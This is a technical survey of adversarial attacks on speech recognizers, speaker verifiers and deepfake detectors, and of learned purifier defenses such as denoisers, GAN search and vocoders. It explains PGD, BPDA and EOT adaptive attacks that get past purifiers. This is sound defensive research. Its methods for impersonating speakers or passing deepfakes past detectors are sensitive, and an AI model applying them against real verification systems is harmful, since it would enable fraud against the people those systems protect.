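# Learned Purification Front Ends for Audio: Denoisers, Speech Enhancement and Diffusion Models

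## Adversarial audio, purifying front ends and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In audio, the change is a faint added signal called the perturbation. A listener hears the same words from the same speaker, but the model returns a different command, sentence or speaker identity. A learned purification front end, or purifier, is a neural network that tries to remove the perturbation before the recording reaches the protected model, which is left unchanged. Purifiers range from denoisers and speech-enhancement networks to generative models such as GANs and diffusion models. In many published tests, they restore most of the accuracy that an attack takes away. Most of the disagreement about purifiers is over whether this protection lasts when the attacker computes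 the perturbation with the purifier in place.

### Attacks on four kinds of speech system

Speech-command recognizers pick one word from a short fixed list. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) were the first to demonstrate an attack on a speech classification model. Without knowing the model's parameters or architecture, they made it return a label of their choice 87% of the time by altering only the least significant bits of some of the audio samples. An attacker who has the model's parameters does better. In *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used such an attack to reduce a spoken-digit classifier's accuracy from 100% to 1%.

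Transcription is a harder target because the output is a whole sentence. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made DeepSpeech, a neural speech-to-text system, return phrases of their choice. For each of 100 recordings they chose ten wrong transcripts, and every attempt produced the chosen text exactly. The average perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The same method made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, and speech as silence. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that listeners could still hear such perturbations. Their own attack hid the perturbation by auditory masking, in which a loud sound covers a quieter one near it in pitch and time. It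 kept the 100% success rate on full sentences, and a human study found the perturbation effectively imperceptible.

A speaker verifier scores how similar a test recording is to an enrolled one and accepts the speaker if the score passes a threshold. The usual attack is impersonation. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked a standard verifier, ECAPA-TDNN, with perturbations more than 30 dB below the speech. The verifier's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false-accept and false-reject rates are equal, rose from 1.25% to 69.35%.

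An attacker trying to fool a deepfake detector starts with a synthetic recording that the detector would catch and perturbs it until it passes as genuine. This doesn't require building a better voice synthesizer. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, got 94% of such recordings past AASIST, a published detector that works on the raw waveform.

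### A purifier in front of a fixed model

Write x for the clean waveform, δ for the perturbation, f for the protected model and g for the purifier. The attacked system without a defense computes f(x + δ). The defended system computes

f(g(x + δ)).

The purifier g should bring g(x + δ) close enough to x for f to give the right answer, but it should also leave clean speech nearly unchanged, so that g(x) ≈ x. These two goals conflict. The second is difficult to meet in deepfake detection, where the purifier can easily remove the faint artifacts that reveal synthetic speech along with the perturbation.

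Defenders favor this arrangement mainly because it leaves f unchanged. The main alternative, adversarial training, trains the model itself on adversarial examples. This takes a lot of computation and protects best against attacks that resemble those in the training set. A digit classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on one type of perturbation kept 71% accuracy against that type and 65% against another. A purifier can also serve several models. Wu and colleagues placed one pretrained diffusion model in front of five classifiers of different design. And a purifier trained only on ordinary speech is not tailored to any particular attack. Kayhan and Yan assume that the detector is fixed and that the defender does not know the type or size of the attack in advance.

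Not every purifier has all these advantages. The denoiser that Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) tested in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition* was trained on pairs of clean and attacked recordings, which required generating a large set of adversarial examples first. This moves part of the work of adversarial training from the recognizer to the front end.

Simpler front ends transform the audio by filtering, compressing or smoothing it. *De-AntiFake* (2025), a paper on voice cloning, calls these transformation-based methods easy to use but not effective. It separates them from reconstruction-based methods, which use a model to restore clean audio and include learned purifiers.

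### What the attacker wants and how much may change

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defense to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without that statement, no experiment could contradict the claim that the defense works.

The goal may be any error at all or one particular output. If y is the correct output and t is an output that the attacker has chosen, then

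untargeted attack: find δ such that f(g(x + δ)) ≠ y

targeted attack: find δ such that f(g(x + δ)) = t.

Targeted and untargeted attacks have clearly different goals when a classifier recognizes ten spoken digits. A verifier or detector has only two outputs, and the attacker normally needs a specific one: the verifier must accept the impostor, or the detector must pass the fake as genuine. In transcription, a single misspelling counts as an untargeted success, but Carlini and Wagner remark that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an adversary.

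The capability is usually a perturbation budget ε, a limit on the size of δ. Two measures of size are common:

L∞ budget: max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, a limit on every individual sample

L2 budget: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε, a limit on total energy.

Take one second of audio at 16 kHz, scaled so that samples lie between −1 and 1. It has 16,000 samples. An L∞ limit of 0.002 lets the attacker move each of them by up to 0.002, which is about 66 steps on the 16-bit scale of an ordinary recording. The energy is greatest when every sample moves by the full amount:

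‖δ‖₂ = √(16000 × 0.002²) = 0.002 × √16000 ≈ 0.253.

Wu and colleagues use a budget of 0.002 for L∞ and 0.253 for L2. On a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, the L2 budget allows every perturbation that the L∞ budget allows, as well as others. For example, an L2 attacker could put all the energy into a tenth of a second and change each of those 1,600 samples by about 0.0063, roughly three times the L∞ limit.

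How loud this is depends on the speech. Suppose the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, which is 20 dB below full scale. Its L2 norm over the second is 0.1 × √16000 ≈ 12.65, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

20 log₁₀(12.65 / 0.253) = 20 log₁₀(50) ≈ 34 dB.

For quiet speech with an amplitude of 0.02, the same perturbation gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, a level at which noise is usually audible. The same perturbation budget can therefore be much more noticeable in some recordings than in others.

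Papers define perturbation budgets differently, so the budgets need converting before they can be compared. Kayhan and Yan set an L∞ limit of 0.005 per sample, about 26 dB below speech of amplitude 0.1, and an L2 limit of 1.0 regardless of clip length. A perturbation of 0.005 in every sample reaches the L2 limit at 2.5 seconds, since 0.005 × √40000 = 1. On longer clips, some perturbations within the L∞ limit exceed the L2 limit. Carlini and Wagner compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the speech. If the speech peaks at 0.5, their average of −31 dB means that making a recognizer output a chosen sentence took a perturbation peaking at about 0.014, seven times the limit for changing a digit in the digit experiments.

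Neither norm measures what people hear, and attackers can use auditory masking to exploit the difference. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets give a highly limited picture of real threats. They still defend using them because a system that fails within a norm budget will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, although one that succeeds may still be unsafe.

### Computing a perturbation

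For an untargeted attack the search for δ is a maximization. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Under an L∞ budget, with step size α, it repeats

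δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₖ), y)), −ε, ε).

The gradient ∇L, taken with respect to the waveform, gives for each sample the direction that increases the loss. PGD moves every sample by α in that direction and then clips any that have left the budget. For an L2 budget the attacker takes a step of length α along the gradient and, if the result is too long, shrinks it back to length ε:

v = δₖ + α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂, and then δₖ₊₁ = v · min(1, ε / ‖v‖₂).

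A targeted attack replaces y with the attacker's chosen output t and reverses the sign of the step to reduce the loss on t.

The number of steps in an attack strongly affects its success. In Joshi and colleagues' tests on an undefended recognizer, seven steps at a budget of 0.01 garbled the transcript but did not bring it near the attacker's chosen phrase. With 500 steps, the transcript moved most of the way to that phrase. A defense that withstands a short attack may therefore still fail against a longer one.

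Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on image classifiers from as many as 100,000 random starting points per image and found that the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions. PGD is therefore a good test of a model, provided that it follows the gradient of the system under attack.

### Attacks that ignore the purifier and attacks that include it

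A purifier-unaware attack breaks that condition. The attacker computes δ against f alone, and the evaluator then switches g on and measures f(g(x + δ)). An adaptive attack uses knowledge of both parts and searches for a δ that raises L(f(g(x + δ)), y). By the chain rule the gradient of the defended system is

∇L(f(g(x + δ)), y) = J(x + δ)ᵀ · ∇L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x + δ),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input. The unaware attack leaves J out altogether, and it also evaluates the gradient of f at the wrong place, at x + δ rather than at g(x + δ).

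Suppose g is a low-pass filter that deletes everything above 4 kHz. An attack on f alone puts part of its perturbation budget above 4 kHz, the filter deletes that part, and accuracy recovers. An attacker who accounts for the filter puts the whole budget below 4 kHz, where it passes through unchanged. Accuracy recovered in the first case because the attack ignored the filter. When Wu and colleagues ran 70-step adaptive attacks on their digit classifier behind a low-pass filter, accuracy was 1%, the same as with no filter.

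Bai and colleagues measured the effect on speaker verification, using the same 50-step attack (a variant of PGD with momentum) in both forms. The table gives equal error rates for three front ends: plain Gaussian noise added to the input; AudioPure, Wu and colleagues' diffusion purifier; and PnP-Gaussian, Bai and colleagues' own network, which adds learned noise. The last column gives the rates for the adaptive examples with the front end removed.

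| Front end | Purifier-unaware attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive examples, front end removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.35% | n/a | n/a |
| Gaussian noise | 3.80% | 41.60% | 2.40% |
| AudioPure | 3.85% | 10.40% | 8.60% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70% | 53.30% | 1.20% |

Plain noise and a diffusion model look equally good under the unaware attack, but one has four times the error of the other under the adaptive attack. The last column shows that the perturbations that defeat the verifier behind PnP-Gaussian have no effect on the bare verifier, whose error on clean speech is 1.25%. Attacks on f and f(g(·)) can produce quite different perturbations, so a test with the first kind provides little information about the second.

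Results for deepfake detection are similar. With Kayhan and Yan's purifier in front of AASIST, the equal error rate was 4.25% under an unaware attack and 25.00% under an adaptive one, though the adaptive test used 240 recordings and the unaware test used 1,200.

*Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021), an early paper on purifying images, calls attacks made without knowledge of the purifier "preprocessor-blind". It treats them as a special case of a transfer attack, in which the attacker works on one model and hopes that the result carries over to another. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who does not know about the defense, and they call defending against one "an absolute bare-minimum". They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. Under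 this principle, the defender can keep the random noise at test time secret because it is drawn anew for each input, but cannot rely on hiding the existence of the purifier.

### When the purifier's gradient is hard to get

An adaptive attack depends on the quality of its gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven appeared robust because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. If g is smooth and differentiable, as an ordinary denoising network is, backpropagating through g and f together is often enough. For the other cases, Athalye et al. describe two remedies that almost every later test of a purifier uses.

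Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with a purifier that the attacker cannot usefully differentiate. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards and, on the way back, replaces it with a simple stand-in. Since g(x) ≈ x, the usual stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. At a given input x̂ this gives

∇f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇f(x) at x = g(x̂).

BPDA sets J to the identity matrix in the chain rule. Athalye and colleagues found that the resulting gradients were slightly wrong but still useful over many steps. However, a purifier's output can be close to its input in value without responding to small changes in the same way. A purifier that works well suppresses certain small changes by design, but the identity approximation treats them as though they passed through unaltered. A successful BPDA attack therefore proves a weakness, but an attack may fail only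 because its gradient was poor.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. A purifier that adds noise gives a different output, and a different gradient, on each run, and a perturbation fitted to one run may fail on the next. The attacker therefore maximizes the average loss over the purifier's random draws r, and estimates its gradient from K runs:

∇E[L(f(gᵣ(x + δ)), y)] ≈ (1/K) · Σ ∇L(f(gᵣ(x + δ)), y), summed over K draws of r.

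The strictest test is a full-gradient attack, which backpropagates through every step of the purifier as well as the protected model. If the purifier is random, the attack also needs expectation over transformation (EOT). Attacking a diffusion purifier this way takes a lot of compute and memory because the purifier runs a large network many times. Researchers have used adjoint, surrogate and checkpointed gradients to make the attack practical.

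The computation an attack requires limits how thoroughly these defenses are tested. Kayhan and Yan chose BPDA with EOT because differentiating through their diffusion model was too demanding. They used 20 PGD steps with 8 random runs per step, or 160 passes through the defense for each recording. At the speeds they report for AASIST, each pass takes at least six seconds, so one attack takes at least a quarter of an hour. They acknowledge that a longer attack might do more damage. This difficulty makes the defense harder to evaluate, and *Keep It Real* (2025), a paper on purifying images by compression, makes the general point that hard-to-compute gradients do not make a defense genuinely robust.

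### Robust accuracy, equal error rate and word error rate

For a classifier the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it still classifies correctly under attack:

robust accuracy = (number of inputs with f(g(x + δ)) = y) / (number of inputs).

Accuracy under attack always depends on the particular attack and budget. Measuring true worst-case accuracy would require the most damaging δ for each input, which nobody can compute exactly for models of this size. Accuracy under any real attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can lower that bound.

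Verifiers and detectors produce a score, and the threshold applied to it determines how often they accept impostors or fakes and how often they reject genuine speakers or recordings. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. The attacked speaker verifier's 69.35% is worse than guessing because the attack makes impostors tend to score above genuine speakers.

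EER can understate how badly an attack damages a deployed system, because the evaluator sets the threshold after seeing the attacked scores, while a deployed system has to fix it beforehand. Against RawGAT-ST, another deepfake detector in Kayhan and Yan's tests, one attack pushed 97.9% of the fakes past the existing threshold, yet the EER was only 20.70%. Most of the fakes scored just high enough to pass but lower than most genuine speech, so raising the threshold afterwards would catch them again.

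Transcription uses word error rate (WER), which compares the output with a reference text:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (words in the reference).

Insertions can push word error rate (WER) above 100%. After a targeted attack, WER can be measured against either the true text or the attacker's text, and Joshi and colleagues report both. The defender wants a low WER against the true text, which means the transcript is still close to correct, and a high WER against the attacker's text, which means the output is far from the phrase the attacker chose.

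Suppose a speaker says "please call my sister tonight" and the attacker's phrase is "unlock every door right now".

| Outcome | Transcript | WER against true text | WER against attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | unlock every door right now | 100% | 0% |
| Purifier stops the phrase only | police fall by cistern tonight | 80% | 100% |
| Purifier restores the speech | please call my sister tonight | 0% | 100% |

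The second and third outcomes are equally good if robustness is measured only by whether the system outputs the attacker's text. The door stays locked in both, but in the second the system doesn't call the sister. That may be acceptable for a voice assistant, since the user can repeat the request. It is little help to anyone who needs the transcript, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service has succeeded.

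Real results fall between these cases. Joshi and colleagues' recognizer had a WER of 4.53% on clean speech. A 500-step attack with a budget of 0.01 raised the WER to 97.81% against the true text, while the WER against the attacker's text was 40.71%. When they added a denoiser and a little random noise, and attacked the whole system adaptively, the WER against the attacker's text rose to 55.40%, but the WER against the true text was still 94.05%.

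## How denoisers, speech-enhancement networks and GANs clean a signal

One second of audio at 16 kHz is a point in a space of 16,000 dimensions. Most points in that space sound like noise, and speech fills only a thin region, called a manifold. Learned purifiers rely on the assumption that clean speech lies on or near this manifold and that a perturbation pushes a recording off it. A network that can learn the manifold from examples can move an attacked recording back to it.

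Close to a clean recording x, where the region is roughly flat, any perturbation splits into a part that runs along the region and a part that points away from it:

δ = δ_along + δ_off.

Moving the recording to the nearest point of the region removes δ_off and leaves δ_along. This kind of purifier works well if δ_off causes most of the harm.

The best-known evidence for the assumption comes from images. Song, Kim and colleagues (2018) found in *PixelDefend* that adversarial images lie mainly where the training distribution has low probability, whatever the attack or the target model. This supports the assumption for the usual attacks, but δ_along can still be harmful, because the protected model may misclassify a natural recording close to x, and an attacker who knows the purifier can search for one.

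### Training on ordinary noise or on stored attacks

A denoising autoencoder compresses a damaged recording into a short code and expands the code again, and training adjusts it until the output matches the undamaged original. A regression denoiser learns from the same kind of pairs but doesn't need the short code. In both cases, training looks for the network parameters φ that minimize

E[ℓ(x, g_φ(x̃))],

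where x is a clean recording, x̃ is a damaged copy of it, and ℓ measures the difference between x and the network's output. Nothing in this formula refers to the protected model f. A small leftover that f is very sensitive to costs the denoiser no more than one that f ignores.

The easiest way to make x̃ is to add ordinary noise. In *Perceptual-Based Deep-Learning Denoiser as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems*, Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021) took a public speech-enhancement network with the DEMUCS architecture and trained it further on about 11,600 recordings of 28 speakers, with white and pink noise added 18 to 30 dB below the speech. The training required no adversarial examples or access to the recognizer.

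The alternative is to attack the training recordings first. Joshi and colleagues ran PGD on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, with L∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.1, L2 budgets from 0.2 to 1.9, and between 10 and 200 steps. They favored larger budgets and longer attacks, stored the results, and trained their denoiser to turn each one back into its clean original. Storing the results meant computing each attack only once, which made 200-step attacks practical. But because they computed these attacks before the denoiser existed, none was designed to get past it. They therefore fine-tuned the denoiser on fresh attacks against the whole system, including the denoiser.

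An attacker fits a perturbation to one recording and one model, unlike ordinary noise, which doesn't depend on what the speaker is saying. In *Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) trained networks on speech mixed with everyday noise and then tested them on adversarial recordings. Their own network raised the signal-to-noise ratio from −1.5 dB to 7.7 dB, but it also damaged the speech, and PESQ, a standard score for speech quality, fell from 1.31 to 1.18. When they added adversarial examples to the training set, PESQ reached 2.78. They had designed the perturbations to withstand playback through a loudspeaker, and at −1.5 dB the perturbations had more power than the speech, so the comparison may not hold for fainter attacks.

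### Comparing the output with clean speech

The simplest choice of ℓ is the squared or absolute difference between the two waveforms, sample by sample. When several clean signals could have produced the same input, a network minimizes the squared error by returning their average, and averages of speech sound muffled. Many denoisers are therefore trained with a loss that compares spectrograms, either in addition to waveforms or instead of them.

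The usual tool is the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and measures the strength and phase of each frequency in each window. Yamamoto, Song and Kim (2019), in *Parallel WaveGAN*, proposed a loss that does this at several window lengths. For each length it has two terms:

L_sc = ‖ |STFT(x)| − |STFT(x̂)| ‖_F / ‖ |STFT(x)| ‖_F

L_mag = (1/N) · ‖ log|STFT(x)| − log|STFT(x̂)| ‖₁.

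Here x̂ is the network's output, N is the number of time-frequency cells, ‖·‖_F is the square root of the summed squares and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The multi-resolution STFT loss adds L_sc and L_mag for each window length and then averages over the M lengths:

L_MR = (1/M) · Σ (L_sc⁽ᵐ⁾ + L_mag⁽ᵐ⁾).

Loud cells dominate L_sc, but L_mag uses logarithms, so it penalizes doubling a cell from 0.001 to 0.002 as much as doubling one from 1 to 2. This helps in a purifier because a faint perturbation stands out most where the speech is quiet.

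A long window separates neighboring frequencies well but blurs events in time, and a short window does the reverse. A network trained on only one STFT can learn to match that spectrogram while producing a poor waveform. When Yamamoto and colleagues trained their speech generator with one window length, listeners rated its output 1.36 out of 5. The rating was 4.06 when they used three lengths of 10, 25 and 50 milliseconds.

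Joshi and colleagues trained their denoiser on the multi-resolution loss alone. Neither of its terms compares phase directly. Sreeram and colleagues added the absolute waveform difference, which is sensitive to phase, and also a perceptual loss:

D(x, x̂) = ‖F(x) − F(x̂)‖₁.

F stands for the internal activations of a separate network, trained on human judgments of whether two recordings sound the same. Sreeram and colleagues kept F fixed and gave all three losses the same weight, 0.45. The perceptual term penalizes audible distortion, including any that the denoiser itself introduces, and in their tests it lowered word error rates slightly at most attack strengths. But D is small by design for recordings that people can't tell apart, so the perceptual term does little to train the denoiser to remove inaudible perturbations, and the waveform and STFT terms have to do this instead.

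### Masks, direct mapping and U-Nets

The denoiser that Joshi and colleagues chose is a TasNet, a network for separating sound sources that also works for speech enhancement. It has an encoder, a separator that computes a mask, and a decoder:

W = ReLU(x̃ ⊛ B)

Ŵ = M(W) ⊙ W

x̂ = decoder(Ŵ).

The encoder slides a bank of learned filters B along the waveform (⊛ is convolution), and ReLU sets negative results to zero. As *Temporal-Spatial Neural Filter* (2020) explains, this replaces the STFT with a transform that the network learns. Joshi and colleagues use 128 filters, each 16 samples long, and advance them 8 samples at a time, which at 16 kHz gives a one-millisecond window every half millisecond. One second of speech becomes about 2,000 frames of 128 values, or about 256,000 numbers in place of 16,000 samples, so the encoder does not compress the signal.

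The separator has 16 convolutional layers. The gap between the frames a layer combines doubles with each layer, so the deepest layers cover many seconds of speech. The separator outputs a mask M with one value for each filter in each frame, and ⊙ means that the network multiplies the mask and the encoding cell by cell. A value near 1 keeps the cell and a value near 0 deletes it. *A Multi-Phase Gammatone Filterbank for Speech Separation via TasNet* (2019) describes a TasNet whose mask can take any non-negative value, so it can also amplify a cell. The decoder turns each frame back into a short piece of waveform and adds the overlapping pieces together, a step that *An empirical study of Conv-TasNet* (2020) calls overlap-and-add.

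Other enhancement networks work on the STFT, whose cells are complex numbers with a magnitude and a phase. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, built two of them with the same backbone and the same squared-error loss. If Y is the STFT of the input, then

direct mapping: Ŝ = d(Y)

complex mask: Ŝ = M(Y) ⊙ Y, with M = 2 tanh(a) + 2j · tanh(b).

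The network computes a and b for each cell, and j is the imaginary unit. Multiplying by a complex number changes a cell's magnitude and rotates its phase. The tanh function keeps the real and imaginary parts of the mask between −2 and 2, so the mask can raise a magnitude by a factor of at most 2√2, about 2.8. The mask can't create a loud sound where the input is silent. Direct mapping has no such limit, because the network computes each output cell directly instead of scaling the input. This helps it restore speech drowned out by noise, but also lets it produce words that nobody said. Makarov and colleagues found the masking network slightly harder to steer toward a chosen sentence.

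A U-Net shortens the signal in stages, processes the short version and lengthens it again. Skip connections carry fine detail from each shortening stage directly to the matching lengthening stage. DEMUCS is a U-Net with a sequence model at the narrowest point, called the bottleneck. Without skip connections, a U-Net would be an autoencoder, and all the information in the output would have to pass through the bottleneck. The connections keep consonants crisp, but they also let a perturbation bypass the bottleneck.

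Yang and colleagues' U-Net works on the raw waveform and treats the attacked recording as a mixture of two sources, the speech and the perturbation. Its upsampling stages contain attention gates. For each moment t, a gate compares the current features with those of every moment up to t, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted average to guide the reconstruction. The group chose attention because an earlier detector had identified attacks through inconsistencies over time. The detector transcribed the opening seconds of a recording alone and compared the result with the opening of the full transcript, since the two often disagree in attacked audio. A network with attention across time might use the same inconsistency to repair the signal instead of only rejecting it.

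All the networks described so far consist of smooth or nearly smooth operations, and backpropagation works through them as it does through the recognizer.

### One utterance through a mask-based denoiser

Suppose a speaker says "please call my sister tonight" and an attacker adds a perturbation to the recording. The encoder turns the recording into cells, and the perturbation slightly raises or lowers the value of each cell. The table shows how the mask changes three of these cells, using invented but plausible numbers.

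| Cell | Clean value | Change from the perturbation | Mask | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel of "call" | 1.000 | +0.030 | 0.98 | 1.009 |
| Pause before "tonight" | 0.001 | +0.030 | 0.05 | 0.0016 |
| First "s" of "sister" | 0.100 | −0.030 | 0.70 | 0.049 |

In the vowel, the mask is close to 1 because speech dominates the cell. The mask multiplies speech and perturbation by the same number, so 98% of the perturbation passes through and the ratio between the two doesn't change. A mask of 0.971 would have restored the clean value, but to produce it the separator would have to detect a 3% error in a loud vowel. An error that small adds little to the training loss, so training does little to correct it.

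The mask removes 95% of what was in the pause, but many recognizers, including Joshi and colleagues', first take the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. On a natural-log scale, the output is 0.44 above the clean value in the pause and only 0.01 above it in the vowel. The recognizer may therefore misclassify a residue that nobody could hear as the start of a sound.

The "s" shows a different problem, because the mask depends on the input. Suppose that for the clean recording the separator gives this cell a mask of 0.95 and an output of 0.095. The perturbation makes the consonant look more like noise, so the mask drops to 0.70 and the output to 0.049. The perturbation alone weakens the consonant by 30%, but the denoiser increases the loss to 48%.

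If ΔW is the change in the encoding and ΔM is the resulting change in the mask, the total effect on the masked encoding is

M ⊙ ΔW + ΔM ⊙ (W + ΔW),

where W and M belong to the clean recording. The first term is the perturbation that leaks through. The second is the speech that the denoiser wrongly deletes or boosts, and it can be much larger than the perturbation when the attacked cell is loud. For the "s", the terms are −0.0285 and −0.0175, which add up to the drop of 0.046. An attacker who ignores the purifier has no control over the second term. An attacker with the purifier's gradient can aim for it.

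Finally, the decoder adds overlapping frames. With a window of 16 samples and a step of 8, each sample is the sum of contributions from two frames, except near the ends of the recording. Random errors left in the two frames partly cancel because their signs often differ, but coordinated errors with the same sign add up.

### Searching among a generator's outputs

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), developed for images, searches for a clean substitute for the attacked input instead of editing the input as a mask does. It needs a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other on clean data. The generator G turns a short random vector z, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and G learns to make that harder. After training, the outputs of G approximate the region where clean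 images lie.

To purify an input x̃, Defense-GAN looks for the code whose output is closest to it,

z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x̃‖²,

and passes G(z*) to the classifier. It starts from a random z and takes L steps of gradient descent,

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₖ) − x̃‖²,

where η is the step size. The squared distance has many local minima, so it repeats the search from R random starting points and keeps the best result. Samangouei and colleagues mostly used L = 200 and R = 10, which comes to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the generator for each image.

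The classifier receives the nearest image to x̃ that G can produce, so anything G can't produce is lost, whether it is a perturbation or an unusual stroke in someone's handwriting. The search also has to stop before it starts to reproduce the perturbation. In the group's tests on handwritten digits, accuracy on clean images kept rising with L, from 93% at 25 steps to 99.6% at 1,600, but accuracy on attacked images peaked at 93% after 400 steps and fell to 91% by 1,600. A generator flexible enough to match every clean input closely can also match some adversarial ones.

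Speech is harder to generate than small images. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a generator on patches of mel spectrogram. A mel spectrogram records the energy in a few dozen frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. Each latent code produced 80 frames, and the group ran the search block by block along the utterance. The results were too smooth, which hurt recognition of clean speech, so they mixed the reconstruction x* with the original spectrogram x̃:

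x** = α · x* + (1 − α) · x̃.

This restores detail but weakens the defense. With α = 0.75, a quarter of the attacker's change to the spectrogram passes directly to the speaker model.

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020), in *Class-Conditional Defense GAN Against End-to-End Speech Attacks*, use a wavelet spectrogram, which they resize to 128 × 128 points, and give the generator a class label along with z. They also change the distance that the search minimizes. An adversarial spectrogram is by construction very close to the clean one in ordinary squared distance, so they compare the eigenvalues of the two spectrograms instead. For a pair of eigenvalues λ and μ, the chordal distance is

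|λ − μ| / (√(1 + λ²) · √(1 + μ²)).

The group's earlier work found that a correction term in this distance was relatively large for adversarial examples, and the search minimizes the difference in that term. The system then needs phase to turn the spectrogram back into sound. Generated phase adds hissing and whining, so Esmaeilpour and colleagues reuse the phase of the input. This makes the speech sound better, but it also carries everything the attacker did to the phase into the purified waveform.

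Their generator tended to collapse during training, after which it could produce only a few kinds of output. In *Cyclic Defense GAN Against Speech Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the same three researchers added a second, simpler generator to stabilize the first. In the new search, the first stage finds a code that makes the main generator's output resemble the input, and the second refines that code until the two generators' outputs agree. The second stage doesn't use the input, so nothing in it directly pulls the output back toward the perturbation. The cyclic network learned more distinct kinds of output than the older one in five of six set-ups, but it collapsed at almost the same point in training.

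The search is the hardest step in any of these purifiers to differentiate. The attacker needs to know how z* changes when the input changes, and each descent step adds a link to the chain:

∂zₖ₊₁/∂x̃ = (I − ηHₖ) · ∂zₖ/∂x̃ + 2η · Jₖᵀ.

Jₖ holds the derivatives of G at zₖ, I is the identity matrix, and Hₖ holds the second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to z. With L = 200, the attacker has to repeat this calculation for 200 steps. Choosing the best of R starting points also makes the output jump wherever a small change in the input changes which starting point is best. Every individual step has an ordinary derivative, so the obstacle is mostly the amount of computation. Samangouei and colleagues count the difficulty as a strength of the method, as do Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, who treat the search as non-differentiable. BPDA avoids the computation by replacing the search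 with the identity on the backward pass. Esmaeilpour and colleagues concede in their 2020 paper that BPDA easily defeats the original Defense-GAN.

### Variational autoencoders and vocoders

Joshi, Villalba and colleagues also tried two generative purifiers that need no search. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network turns the spectrogram into a mean and a variance for each entry of the latent code. The system draws z from that distribution, and a decoder network predicts the clean spectrogram from it. Training maximizes

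E[log P(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x̃) ‖ P(z)).

The first term favors accurate reconstruction of the clean x. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x̃) differs from a fixed standard normal distribution P(z), and limits how much information about the input can pass through z. A tight limit is meant to leave room for the words and the voice but not for a faint perturbation. The group gave the encoder noisy speech and trained the decoder to output clean speech, so the model is also a denoising autoencoder. It runs in a single pass and is fully differentiable. The random draw of z only requires the attacker to average gradients over several draws, as in EOT.

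Their other purifier is a vocoder, a network that speech synthesizers use to turn a mel spectrogram into a waveform. The front end computes the mel spectrogram of the attacked recording, discards the recording, and has the vocoder speak it again. Parallel WaveGAN, the vocoder they chose, takes the spectrogram together with random noise as long as the waveform and produces all the samples at once. Its generator minimizes

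L_MR + 4 · E[(1 − D(x̂))²],

where D is the discriminator's score for the generated waveform x̂, close to 1 for audio that it takes to be real.

In Yamamoto and colleagues' original set-up, the spectrogram has 80 bands and a new frame every 12.5 milliseconds, so each second of audio is represented by 6,400 numbers instead of 24,000 samples. Resynthesis discards the original phase and all detail finer than a band, along with anything the attacker hid there. The class-conditional GAN, by contrast, keeps the input's phase.

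The band energies remain, and the speaker model in this study takes log-mel energies as its input. A perturbation has to change those energies to fool such a model, and a vocoder learns to reproduce the energies it receives. However, the 2021 paper *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, which uses resynthesis to detect attacks, argues that a vocoder trained only on real speech should turn attacked features into their genuine counterparts. This argument applies the off-manifold assumption to spectrograms, and it holds only for changes that no natural voice would produce. If the perturbation moves the energies toward those of another real speaker, nothing in the vocoder's training would lead it to correct them.

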